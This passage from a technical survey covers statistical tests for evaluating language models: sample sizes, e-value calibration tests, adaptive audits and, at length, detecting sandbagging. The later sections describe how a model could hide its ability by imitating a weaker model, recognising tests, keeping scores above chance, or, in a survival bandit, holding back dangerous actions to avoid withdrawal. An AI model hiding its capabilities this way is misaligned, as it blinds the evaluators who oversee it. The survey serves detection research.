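If the claim is about the benchmark itself, such as "this model would get 90% of these 200 questions right", then each answer also reduces the number of unknown ones, and the uncertainty reaches zero at the last question. The number of items needed is approximately:

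n = n₀ × N / (N − 1 + n₀)

Here N is the size of the pool and n₀ is the number of items needed for an unlimited pool. The number of items falls from the quick formula's 69 to about 51 for a pool of 200 and 41 for a pool of 100. A sequential test must use odds that change as the pool empties.

If the claim is about questions of this kind in general, the pool is only a sample of them, so even testing all 200 questions leaves the uncertainty of a 200-item sample. The evaluator should then use the ordinary binomial odds and the full 69 to 78 items, because the smaller number from the first calculation does not support the broader claim.

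### Two e-value tests for calibration

The comparisons so far concern a model with one confidence level. Two tests use e-values to check calibration across a range of forecasts.

*A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2023) replaces the bins of the classical Hosmer–Lemeshow test with a bet on each answer. The stated confidence sets the odds, and betting against them requires an estimate of the real accuracy at each confidence. The test therefore splits the answers at random into two halves, fits a curve of accuracy against confidence to one half, and uses the curve to bet on the other. The curve can take any shape that never falls as confidence rises. The test averages the results over many random splits and rejects calibration if the average is 20 or more.

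Henzi and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the test, which averages over every possible ordering of the data, would eventually detect essentially any miscalibration. This holds even if the model's real accuracy falls as its confidence rises, a pattern the fitted curve cannot represent. The ideal version takes far too long to compute, and the guarantee does not apply to the practical version.

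They compared the practical test to the classical one in 1,000 simulations at each of four sample sizes, from 1,024 to 8,192. With the data split into equal halves, the practical test's false-alarm rate was between 0.1% and 1.0%, while the classical test's was between 4.5% and 6.2%. The practical test was also less powerful, and detected slight miscalibration reliably only with more than 2,000 observations. A version given the true probabilities had about as much power as the classical test, so most of the loss of power comes from estimating where the model is miscalibrated.

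This makes the test a poor choice for a few hundred items. In the running example, a bettor who already knows that the accuracy is 80% needs about 68 items to reach 20. If half the items are used to learn the accuracy, the total is about 135, even if they reveal it exactly.

The e-value test's result depends less on arbitrary choices than the classical test's does. Henzi and colleagues predicted credit card defaults in Taiwan, adjusted the predictions to improve their calibration, and tested them on 6,000 customers. They ran the classical test with 80 reasonable ways of drawing the bins. For one set of adjusted predictions, the p-values ranged from almost 0 to 0.91, so a researcher could have reached either conclusion by choosing the bins. The e-value for the same predictions was 20.04, just high enough to reject calibration. When they repeated the test with different random splits, the e-value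 ranged from about 16 to 27, on both sides of the cut-off, even though each run averaged 10,000 splits.

Despite its name, this "safe" test works on a batch of fixed size. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) presents a test that an evaluator can check after every forecast. It applies to forecasts that give a full probability distribution, for example over tomorrow's temperature. For each outcome, the evaluator records how much of the forecast distribution lay below it. If the forecasts are calibrated, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cluster near 1 if the forecasts are consistently too low, and at both ends if the forecasts are too narrow. The bettor estimates the distribution of the earlier values and bets that the next one will follow it.

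In simulations with 360 forecasts, this test had similar power to established fixed-length tests, as long as the evaluator could stop when the e-value reached 20. Its power was lower if the evaluator looked only at the final e-value. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check for whether values follow a given distribution, was better than the e-value test at detecting forecasts that were consistently too high or too low, but worse at detecting forecasts that were too wide or too narrow.

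An evaluator who waits until the end to test can miss miscalibration, as wind forecasts for the German city of Schwerin show. Over the full period of about five years, the recorded values looked evenly spread, and the final e-value was close to zero. But at the end of 2011 the e-value had exceeded 10 million. The forecasts were biased in one direction until then and in the other afterwards, so the errors cancelled out. The earlier peak is still valid evidence against calibration. An AI model that a developer updates during a long evaluation could show the same pattern.

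For language models, this test suits numerical forecasts better than right-or-wrong answers with a single stated confidence. The bets on individual answers described in the previous section can be used for right-or-wrong answers.

### Audits that search for weak spots

An auditor looking for failures chooses questions based on the model's earlier answers, not at random. If the model struggles with chemistry, the auditor asks more about chemistry. This makes an ordinary estimate of average accuracy meaningless. Zhou and colleagues work out which claims such an audit can support.

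They define a failure mode as a group of questions that makes up at least a set share of all questions (5% in their experiments) and on which the model's accuracy is below a threshold. The audit tests two null hypotheses. The model's null is that no failure mode exists. The auditor's null is that the auditor's search will find a failure mode within a budget of m items and stay on failing groups from then on. The model fails the audit if the model's null is rejected and passes if the auditor's null is rejected.

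At most one of these null hypotheses can be true, so the auditor can test both at the 5% level without a stricter cut-off. But both can be false if a failure mode exists and the auditor misses it, in which case the model correctly passes this particular audit despite having the flaw. The two nulls become exact opposites only as the budget grows without limit, and only if the auditor's search is certain to eventually find a failure mode if one exists.

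The auditor tests the model's null by choosing groups and betting on wrong answers in them. The guarantee holds even when each choice depends on everything seen so far. Zhou and colleagues compare four ways of betting. The simplest assumes a fixed accuracy below the threshold, and a second learns the accuracy as it goes. The other two are versions of these that split the starting money among bets that begin at different times, so that right answers early in the search do not use up all of it.

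Testing the auditor's null is harder. Zhou and colleagues prove that no test that is valid at every stopping time can certify a pass before item m with probability above its false-alarm rate. Suppose the budget is 40 items and two audits are identical for the first 39. Only the first audit finds a failure mode, at item 40. No test can distinguish the two before then, so a test that often passed the second model early would pass the first just as often. The auditor therefore has to wait until the budget is used up before betting that the model's accuracy is above the threshold.

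A pass can therefore take much longer than a failure. If the threshold is 85% and the model is right on 94% of the chosen questions, the second bet reaches 20 after about 76 items, or about 115 including the budget of 40.

In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a model's scores on 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. The simulated model was at least 85% accurate in biology and physics. In chemistry, its accuracy was 25% to 40% in the worst version, 50% to 75% in a middle one and 60% to 77% in the mildest. A fourth version had no weakness. The threshold was 85%, and the auditor could check at most 250 questions. The adaptive auditor had no subject labels. It used a small neural network to predict from a question's text whether the model would get it wrong, retrained the network after every answer, and asked the questions with the lowest predicted scores.

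In 100 runs of each version, the adaptive auditor found the weakness far more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans, who often passed the flawed models. Betting with a learned accuracy and spread-out starting times worked best. Models without the weakness passed at high rates, but the better auditors needed more questions to pass them because they kept finding the hardest questions.

An auditor who already knew the weak spot needed only 15 to 25 observations. If accuracy is 62.5% in chemistry and 90% elsewhere, a well-chosen bet on chemistry questions alone grows to 20 times its starting stake after about 20 items. Chemistry makes up 42% of the questions, so accuracy on a random mixture is about 79%, and rejecting an accuracy of 85% would take about 200 items, ten times as many as testing chemistry alone.

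The second experiment used real errors from a language model that had extracted information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. Human experts had checked all 28 categories in every note, giving 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but this ranged from 58% to 100% by category, and 11 categories were below the threshold of 83%. Over 40 runs of up to 400 comparisons each, only an auditor who knew the weak categories in advance did better than the same betting method, which again had the most power and needed the fewest observations of the remaining methods. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

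The GPQA experiment shows that the statistics work, but provides no evidence about any real model's weaknesses. Both experiments used automated auditors, and Zhou and colleagues leave human auditors to future work. If the auditor writes new questions instead of drawing them from an existing set, a failure still reveals a real weakness, but that weakness may affect less than 5% of actual use.

### Choosing questions to estimate accuracy

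An evaluator who only wants to measure the model's accuracy on a benchmark might also need fewer items if they choose them well. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will get right. They ask the questions that should narrow the confidence sequence fastest, and stop when it is narrow enough.

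Some questions are more likely to be chosen than others, so the method has to correct for this. It starts from the predicted average accuracy and adjusts it using the difference between the actual and predicted result on each chosen question, giving more weight to questions that were less likely to be chosen. This keeps the estimate right on average even if the predictions are poor.

The correction also limits how much the evaluator can bet, because a question with a small chance of selection could produce a huge adjustment. In one version, each of 500 questions was guaranteed only a twentieth of its chance under uniform sampling. At an accuracy of 90%, this cuts the largest allowed upward bet to about an eleventh of its size under uniform sampling.

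In simulations with 500 questions, uniform random sampling sometimes needed fewer questions than more sophisticated selection rules, even when the evaluator knew the model's true chance of success on every question. No selection rule was best in all five settings, which ranged from models much like the earlier ones to models with different strengths. Uniform sampling combined with the simpler of two betting methods was competitive in all of them. The other method, based on likelihood ratios, usually did better with perfect predictions, but bad predictions reduced its performance more.

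The evidence is thin, since each of the five settings rests on 16 runs with simulated answers, and Hsu and Shekhar describe their paper as preliminary. Still, the result fits the theory. It also does not contradict Zhou and colleagues, because concentrating on a few questions helps an auditor find a weak spot but makes an estimate of the average less accurate.

### Which test to use

For a set of 50 to 100 items that the model has already answered, the exact fixed-length test is the best choice. It always gives a verdict, it has more power at that size than Wald's test or the e-process, and anyone can check it. If the answers arrive one at a time and each costs money to grade, the evaluator can use Holmes and Walker's rule to stop early without losing power.

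Wald's test is best when items are expensive, the pool has well over 100 of them, and the evaluator can specify the two accuracies the test should distinguish. It is the only one of the three that quickly passes a good model as well as failing a bad one. But an evaluator who needs to limit false passes to 5% has to lower the acceptance boundary, which makes the test longer.

The e-process suits an evaluation with no planned end, such as monitoring a deployed model, or one that other people may extend later. The evaluator should spread the bets over several accuracies unless they have a firm idea of how overconfident the model is. For testing calibration across many confidence levels with a few hundred items, a fixed-length test with simulated cut-offs is better. The safe Hosmer–Lemeshow test becomes attractive with several thousand items, especially if people might dispute the choice of bins.

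An auditor with a good idea of where a model fails should test those items with a sequential betting test, since 20 items may be enough to demonstrate the failure. To estimate average accuracy, an evaluator should draw questions at random.

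## Why a model that imitates a weaker one can pass a test of any length

Every test so far compares a model's answers with those the null hypothesis predicts. If a sandbagging model answers exactly as a weaker, honest model would, there is no difference to detect, however many items the evaluator uses. If the imitation is imperfect, the number of items needed to detect it depends on how much the two models' answers differ.

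### The identification argument

The argument has three premises:

- The evaluator sees only the record of the evaluation, meaning the questions, the answers and any stated confidences.
- A weaker honest model could have produced that record, and the evaluator has no other grounds for ruling this out.
- During the evaluation, the capable model produces every possible record with the same probability as the weaker model. In statistical terms, their answers have the same joint distribution. This covers which items each model gets right and how its errors go together, as well as its average score.

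The likelihood ratio between the two models is therefore 1 for every record. A test is a rule that sorts records into "reject" and "do not reject", so it must reject both models equally often. If it wrongly flags the honest model 5% of the time, it also flags the sandbagger 5% of the time. Its power equals its false-alarm rate whether it uses 50 items or 5,000.

Stopping early or choosing questions based on earlier answers does not help distinguish the two models, provided they also match after every possible history of questions and answers. Any bet that is fair when the honest model answers is also fair when the imitator answers, so the bettor's chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake is still at most 5%. Reversing the null hypothesis does not help either, because a test that assumes the model is sandbagging clears the honest model no more often than it clears the imitator.

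*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses a more general form of this result. The total variation distance (TV) between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of records. A test's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. If the two models are equally likely beforehand, even the best test gives the wrong verdict with probability (1 − TV)/2, so it does no better than guessing when TV is zero.

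Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies the same reasoning to a model's aims. If two models with different aims behave identically throughout an evaluation, no amount of behavioural data from that evaluation can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro calls this a conditional impossibility result because it depends on such models existing.

Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions correctly but imitates a model that gets 40% right. An evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on an accuracy of 80% against a null of 40%, so each right answer doubles the wealth and each wrong one divides it by three. If the model answered at its real ability, the wealth would reach 20 after about nine items. If it imitates the weaker model and gets 20 of 50 questions right, the wealth falls to about five billionths.

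This is overwhelming evidence against a model that is trying and gets 80% right, but it is not evidence against a stronger model imitating one whose ability is 40%. If the evaluator thought an honest weak model was nine times as likely as an imitator before the test, it is still nine times as likely afterwards.

### Calibrated underperformance

A model that lowers its confidence along with its accuracy stays calibrated, as in the 50-question example at the start. Suppose it is right 40% of the time and states 40% confidence. An evaluator could use 206 items in an equivalence test with a ten-point margin, and the model would pass 80% of the time, as an honest model would. The evaluator could then correctly report that the model is calibrated to within ten points, even though it is hiding 40 points of ability. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026)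 makes the similar point that models in general can have good calibration scores while making many avoidable errors.

If the model lowered its accuracy but not its stated confidence, it would state 80% confidence and be right 40% of the time. An exact binomial test detects that gap with ten items, but the gap looks like ordinary overconfidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured stated confidence on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions, for models that were right 16% to 29% of the time. Their average confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, so a 40-point gap would hardly stand out.

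If the model lowered only its confidence, it would state 40% confidence but be right 80% of the time. A test for underconfidence needs 11 items to detect this. But the model would not have hidden its ability, since it would still score 80%.

### How many items an imperfect imitation takes to detect

When the imitation is imperfect, the likelihood ratio drifts away from 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average growth of its logarithm per item when the sandbagger is answering. As in the earlier betting tests, the average number of items needed is roughly:

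n = ln(1/alpha) / divergence per item

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that this is a lower limit for any sequential test that keeps its false-alarm rate at alpha and is certain to detect the difference eventually. Their proof assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution, as when the evaluator draws items at random. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the same reasoning lowers the limit from 3.0 to about 1.9 divided by the divergence if the test needs only 80% power.

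| Divergence per item (nats) | Average items, 5% false-alarm rate | Average items, 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 46 |
| 0.03 | 100 | 154 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 461 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The null hypothesis usually covers many possible honest models, and the number of items needed depends on the sandbagger's divergence from the closest one. Suppose the sandbagger aims for 40% and scores 50% by mistake. Its divergence from an honest 40% model is 0.020, so detecting the mistake would take about 147 items. But an honest model could also score 50%, and its average would be the same as the sandbagger's. Missing the target is therefore evidence of sandbagging only if the evaluator knows what an honest model would have scored. The evidence has to be a pattern that no plausible honest model would produce.

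Outside knowledge can narrow the range of plausible models. If a developer has good reason to expect a model of this size and training to score 80%, a score of 40% is suspicious. That suspicion is only as reliable as the developer's forecast.

### Knowing which items count

A model that hides an ability in tests and uses it elsewhere has to recognise the tests. Santos-Grueiro derives an upper bound of √(2 × I) on the total variation distance between the model's behaviour in tests and in use, where I is the information that its input carries about whether it is being tested. If the input carries no such information, a model that underperforms in tests must underperform in use as well.

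Suppose half the model's conversations are tests. To score 40% in tests and 80% on the same kinds of question in use, it needs cues that let it guess correctly at least 70% of the time whether it is being tested. This follows from Srivastava's error formula with a distance of 0.4.

Current models may well be able to do this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real use, and asked which were which. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. An AUROC of 0.89 is high enough to allow a 40-point difference in accuracy, but 0.76 may not be.

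These figures come from asking the models directly, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. Treating them this way assumes the models answered honestly, which a sandbagging model might not do.

Suppose the model fails to recognise 10% of the items as test items and answers those at its real ability, raising its accuracy from 40% to 44%. Even an evaluator who knows that an honest weak model would score exactly 40% needs about 900 items to detect the difference. If the evaluator also knows which items the model failed to recognise, perhaps because they were disguised as ordinary requests, about nine of those are enough.

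Srivastava considers a model that matches an honest one except on a small share of inputs. A test provides no evidence either way until it includes one of those inputs. If they make up 1% of all inputs, an evaluator needs about 161 random items for an 80% chance of drawing at least one and, by the rule of three, about 300 for a 95% chance.

### Matching the errors as well as the average

Imitating a weaker model's average score is much easier than imitating its errors. Suppose an honest weak model gets 60% of the easier half of the items right and 20% of the harder half. A sandbagger that gets 40% of each half right has the same expected score. But its divergence from the weak model is 0.093 per item, so an evaluator who knows which items weak models find hard could detect the sandbagging with about 32 items.

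Honest models' errors are regular enough for this comparison to be useful. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and measured their errors. Errors on the same item had a correlation of 0.91 between two attempts by one model and 0.83 between different models, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models also tend to choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this agreement is stronger between models that share a developer, an architecture or a similar size. An imitator therefore has to reproduce many features of the weaker model's errors, including how consistently it repeats them.

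An imitation can still be good enough to fool people. Taylor and colleagues trained a strong model to imitate a weaker one, then gave it and four other models to a team of evaluators. After 160 person-hours, the team had found nothing suspicious in the imitator's transcripts and called it the only one of the five that should be deployed. They also wrongly suspected all three honest models. A model sandbagging on its own initiative would have to predict a weaker model's errors without such training, and there is little evidence on how well one could.

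### Coordinating across conversations

Evaluators usually ask each question in a separate conversation, so neither an imitator nor an honest model can see its earlier answers. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable links between one model's answers to different questions when the answers were drawn independently. Links appeared when all the questions shared a random seed or a prompt with the same worked examples. An imitator that matches the weaker model's probabilities on each item therefore does not need to coordinate its answers across questions.

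A model that randomly decides whether to answer each question correctly has trouble when the questions come in separate conversations. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models to choose between two letters with set probabilities. None could do this reliably without an external source of random numbers. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, they almost always chose the likelier letter. A model that tried to answer correctly 40% of the time in this way would get nearly everything wrong, which is itself suspicious on a multiple-choice test.

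Showing the models their earlier choices created a different flaw. Foster asked them to choose one letter a third of the time, in runs of ten choices. Gemma 4 chose that letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 runs, whereas independent choices would produce that count in about 12.

An evaluator could detect a quota like this quickly. If a model gets exactly four answers right in every ten, each set of ten multiplies the likelihood ratio by about four, because an honest model that is right 40% of the time would get exactly four right in only about 25% of sets. Three sets, or 30 items, take the ratio past 20.

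These weaknesses may not last. All six of Foster's models came close to the requested probabilities when they had a random-number tool. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that further training made 12 models better at sampling from a requested distribution. Isolating copies of a model also doesn't rule out a shared plan. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) describes how separate copies might coordinate through tendencies they acquired in training.

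### Sandbagging in a survival bandit

If an evaluator can specify exactly how a sandbagger and an honest weak model would each behave, a likelihood-ratio test can separate them as well as any test could. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for a simulated agent. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards. In this version, the game ends if the agent earns too much reward too early.

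The agent faces 50 evaluation tasks and chooses one of five actions in each. Every result gets a danger score from 0 to 90, which is also the agent's reward. The most dangerous action scores 78.4 on average and the safest 2.4. If the running total reaches a threshold, the evaluators withdraw the agent and it loses everything it has gained. Otherwise, the agent can act without supervision for a further period.

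Dyer and colleagues show that the value of the best strategy has two parts:

value = expected reward in the rest of the evaluation + probability of surviving it × later rounds × 78.4

With 100 later rounds, one extra percentage point of survival is worth 78.4, as much as one dangerous action now. When the total is close to the threshold, the agent therefore does best by choosing the action most likely to score zero. Dyer and colleagues prove that the agent starts playing safe at lower totals as the later period becomes longer or more rewarding. In simulations with a threshold of 1,000, the agent chose the most dangerous action for the first five to ten tasks and then mixed in weaker ones. With a threshold of 200, it switched to the safest action sooner and chose it more often.

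The test's null hypothesis is that the agent is sandbagging by following this optimal strategy, and the alternative is that it is incompetent and always takes the safest action. The test divides the probability of the observed scores under incompetence by their probability under sandbagging, and rejects the sandbagging hypothesis if the ratio is high enough. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test that wrongly rejects sandbagging at the same rate has more power against this alternative.

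Dyer and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations under each hypothesis. With a threshold of 500, the test separated the two hypotheses almost perfectly, however long the later period was. With stricter thresholds, it got worse as the later period grew. At a threshold of 100 it became almost useless, because a second "extremely dangerous" result would end the evaluation. A sandbagger with much to gain later therefore behaves almost exactly like an incompetent agent, and the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent from learning how strict the threshold is or how much freedom it would have afterwards.

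The test needs both strategies because each supplies one term of the ratio. If either is wrong, the test is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. For example, an honest agent of middling ability might usually take the second-safest action, which scores 10 a quarter of the time, compared with 1% for the safest action. The test could then misclassify that agent as a sandbagger. An agent that knows about the test could also depart from the optimal strategy to avoid detection, as Dyer and colleagues acknowledge.

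An evaluator of a real language model knows neither strategy. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* noted in April 2026 that no one had yet tried the test empirically.

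## Signs of sandbagging in the answers

A model that imitates a weaker one imperfectly may leave signs of sandbagging in its answers. It might score below chance on multiple-choice questions, favour certain answer letters, or miss easy questions as often as hard ones. A few dozen items can reveal any of these patterns, but each also has innocent causes.

### Scores below chance

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people who fake memory loss or brain damage. Their solution, symptom validity testing, uses questions with a fixed set of options. Someone who doesn't know the answers can only guess, so they will score at about chance. A score reliably below chance implies that the person knows some of the right answers and is avoiding them.

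*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row, and someone guessing would get ten in a row wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

For a language model, the evaluator can use the exact binomial test with guessing as the null hypothesis. If each item has m options, a guesser gets all n items wrong with probability (1 − 1/m)^n. This probability falls below 5% at 5 items with two options each, 11 items with four options, and 29 items with ten options.

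Milder avoidance takes many more items to detect. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the items, avoids all of those answers and guesses on the rest.

| Options per item | Chance score | Items needed if every answer is wrong | Score with milder avoidance | Items needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5 | 30% | 37 |
| 4 | 25% | 11 | 15% | about 103 |
| 10 | 10% | 29 | 6% | about 300 |

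With 37 two-option items, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis that the model is guessing if it gets 13 or fewer right. Adding options to each item weakens this test because a guesser's expected score is closer to zero, which leaves less room to score below it.

Extra options also make the test easier to evade. If a model knows a share K of the answers, deliberately misses a share d of those and guesses on the rest, its expected score is:

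K × (1 − d) + (1 − K) / m

This is below chance only if d is greater than 1 − 1/m, whatever K is. The model has to miss more than half of the answers it knows on two-option items, more than three quarters on four-option items and more than 90% on ten-option items. A model that could score 80% on four-option questions but aims for 40% stays well above the 25% expected by chance, so a test for below-chance scores won't detect it, however many items the test has.

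### The record in people

Tests for below-chance scores rarely flag honest people but miss many fakers. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies these tests flag 40% to 60% of people who fake an impairment and pass about 95% of those who have one. If the test flags half of fakers, a below-chance score multiplies the odds of faking by about ten, while a pass roughly halves them.

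The detection rate is low because many people who fake try to score near chance. In the studies that Orthey and colleagues cite, about 40% of participants avoided the right answers. Another 45% to 50% guessed that the examiner would look for avoidance, so they mixed right and wrong answers.

People may be more willing to fail when a test looks hard. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) compared three tests in 1,032 people with alleged brain injuries, toxic exposure or chronic pain. On two of the tests, the sections that seemed harder produced more below-chance scores. Using several tests also produced more below-chance scores than using one.

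Some clinicians accept more false alarms to catch more fakers. Binder and Chafetz (2017), in *Determination of the smoking gun of intent*, argue for a 20% significance level instead of 5%. On a 50-item test with two options, this raises the cut-off from 18 right answers to 21, and about 16% of people who only guess would fail.

Clinicians can catch more people who fake impairment by comparing their scores with those of real patients instead of with chance. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, in which people see 50 drawings and then pick each one out of a pair. Guessing would give about 25 right answers, but a score of 45 or less is already suspicious, because the task is much easier than it looks to someone faking memory loss.

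Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues (2021), in *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment*, report that developers usually set such cut-offs so that at least 90% of people with significant impairments pass. They regard a score significantly below chance as wilful avoidance, and as support for a finding of malingering if the person has something to gain. They do not consider failing a single test at a higher cut-off sufficient, and they warn that a pass may not rule out faking. They also say that the tests depend on people not knowing how the tests work. A language model's training data may include descriptions of them.

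### A pilot with small language models

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the below-chance test on three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini). Cacioli registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The models answered 500 ten-option MMLU-Pro questions in each of four subjects.

Each model answered every question under four conditions, for 24,000 answers in total. The first prompt told the model to underperform deliberately, as if it were much weaker. The second asked for honest answers, and the third warned that the test was high-stakes. The fourth condition split the questions among three prompts. One told the model to answer like a struggling student, another to disagree with the consensus, and the last to pick the answer least likely to be correct.

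Cacioli instructed three models to underperform and tested each on four subjects, which gave 12 scores. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, the test allowed a rate of 0.083% for each score, so a score counted as below chance only if the model got 29 or fewer of 500 questions right. The plan required at least three scores that low. None were, and the lowest was 15.6%, well above the 10% expected by chance.

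| Model and instruction | Physics | Law | Psychology | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honest | 27% | 26% | 58% | 49% |
| Llama, underperform | 17% | 16% | 42% | 30% |
| Llama, least likely answer | 11% | 15% | 34% | 25% |
| Qwen, honest | 34% | 30% | 63% | 55% |
| Qwen, underperform | 27% | 31% | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen, least likely answer | 3% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| Phi, honest | 26% | 27% | 63% | 52% |
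| Phi, underperform | 22% | 24% | 60% | 51% |
| Phi, least likely answer | 5% | 8% | 3% | 3% |

Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction to underperform, and gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions in each subject. Llama followed it and missed 35% to 70% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, but mainly by choosing the middle letters. E made up 32% of its answers and F made up 26%. In physics, this raised its accuracy by 33 points on questions where E was correct and lowered it by 23 points where A was correct.

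Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when told exactly how, by picking the least likely answer. Cacioli writes that their eight low scores would survive a correction for multiple tests, but each score comes from only about 167 questions, and only four would meet the pilot's 0.083% standard. Pooling the four subjects gives a clearer result. Qwen got about 5.7% of the questions right and Phi about 4.9%, and random guessing would produce scores that low less than one time in 1,000.

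In the pilot, small models told to do badly did not do so by avoiding right answers. This does not refute the logic of the below-chance test. Cacioli notes that larger models, which follow instructions more reliably, might avoid right answers when told to do badly.

### Favoured answer positions

Llama's preference for E and F could have arisen because the wrong answers at those positions happened to be especially tempting. Cacioli's follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, tested this with the same models and 2,000 questions by rotating each question's ten options by a random number of places. Unlike a full shuffle, this kept the options in the same cyclic order.

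Only Llama's score fell enough to count as sandbagging, from 38.0% to 21.7%. Its answers clustered at the same letters whether or not the options were rotated. It chose E 51.2% of the time with the original order and 49.9% with the rotated one, and the shares for F and G changed by less than a percentage point. With rotated options, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

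Individual answers were less consistent. Cacioli had planned to conclude that the model was tracking positions if it gave the same letter before and after the rotation on more than half the questions. It gave the same letter on 37.3%, followed the content to its new position on 19.7%, and did neither on 43.0%. The result was ambiguous under the registered rule. Llama seems to have been biased towards the middle letters, but the content still influenced which questions got which letter.

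A check for favoured letters needs few items if the preference is strong. Suppose an honest model chooses each of ten letters equally often, and a sandbagger chooses one of them half the time. An evaluator who doesn't know which letter to expect needs 12 items for 80% power, and flags the model if any letter appears five or more times. But honest models also have preferences. If they might choose one letter up to 15% of the time, the evaluator needs 19 items and has to raise the threshold to eight.

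Cacioli measures the spread of letters by their entropy, scaled so that 1 means equal use of all ten and 0 means always the same one. Llama's entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681 when it sandbagged. Like ECE, this measure is biased on small samples. A model that chooses letters uniformly at random has an average entropy of about 0.96 on 50 items and 0.89 on 20. Cacioli's cut-off of 0.90, which worked on 2,000 items, would therefore flag many honest models tested on only 20.

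Whether sandbagging shows in the answers also depends on how the instruction is worded. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, gave six instructions to Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A vague instruction lowered their accuracy by eight or nine points but left entropy at about 0.92, above the cut-off. The models still did better on questions that they normally got right. The check for favoured letters would have missed this sandbagging, and so would a test for below-chance scores, since both models still got about 30% right.

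The most elaborate instruction was to find the most likely answer and then choose a different one. Given this instruction, Llama-3-8B chose the letter I 99.9% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B chose it 87.4% of the time. Their accuracy no longer depended on how hard the questions were. A more capable model would probably follow such an instruction properly, and its answers might then show no favoured letter.

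### Difficulty profiles

A sandbagging model also has to select which questions to miss, and in people, the pattern of errors can reveal faking. Orthey and colleagues describe a 100-question reasoning test by Frederick and Foster in which people who were faking scored below chance on the easy questions and moved towards chance as the questions got harder. People who answer honestly start with high scores on the easy questions and do worse as the difficulty increases.

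Suppose half of an evaluation's items are easy and half are hard. An honest weak model gets 95% of the easy items and 25% of the hard ones right. A sandbagger that knows every answer misses 40% of each kind. Both score 60% overall, but the sandbagger makes eight times as many errors on the easy items.

A sequential test can use this difference. Each wrong answer to an easy item multiplies the likelihood ratio by 8 (0.40/0.05), and each right answer multiplies it by 0.63 (0.60/0.95). If the model is sandbagging, the natural logarithm of the ratio grows by an average of 0.556 per easy item. By the usual approximation, the ratio then reaches 20 after about six easy items on average, or about seven allowing for overshoot. A fixed-length test also needs seven easy items, and rejects the honest profile if the model misses two or more.

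But an even weaker honest model might also get only 60% of the easy items right, so the evaluator has to look at the hard ones too. Item response theory, which test designers use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions, makes this comparison systematic. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 for every item in the example, an honest model that gets 60% of the easy items right would get only about 3% of the hard ones right, while the sandbagger gets 60%. The honest profile that best fits the sandbagger's answers is still 95% on easy items and 25% on hard ones. An evaluator who knows that profile can detect the difference with about seven randomly mixed items on average, ignoring overshoot.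 An evaluator who must also estimate the model's ability from the same answers needs more items.

A person-fit statistic reduces the comparison to one number. To compute it, the evaluator takes the log-likelihood of the model's answers at its estimated ability, subtracts the value expected from an honest model, and divides by the standard deviation. Honest models average about 0. In the example, with five easy and five hard items, the sandbagger averages about −4 if the evaluator already knows the honest profile.

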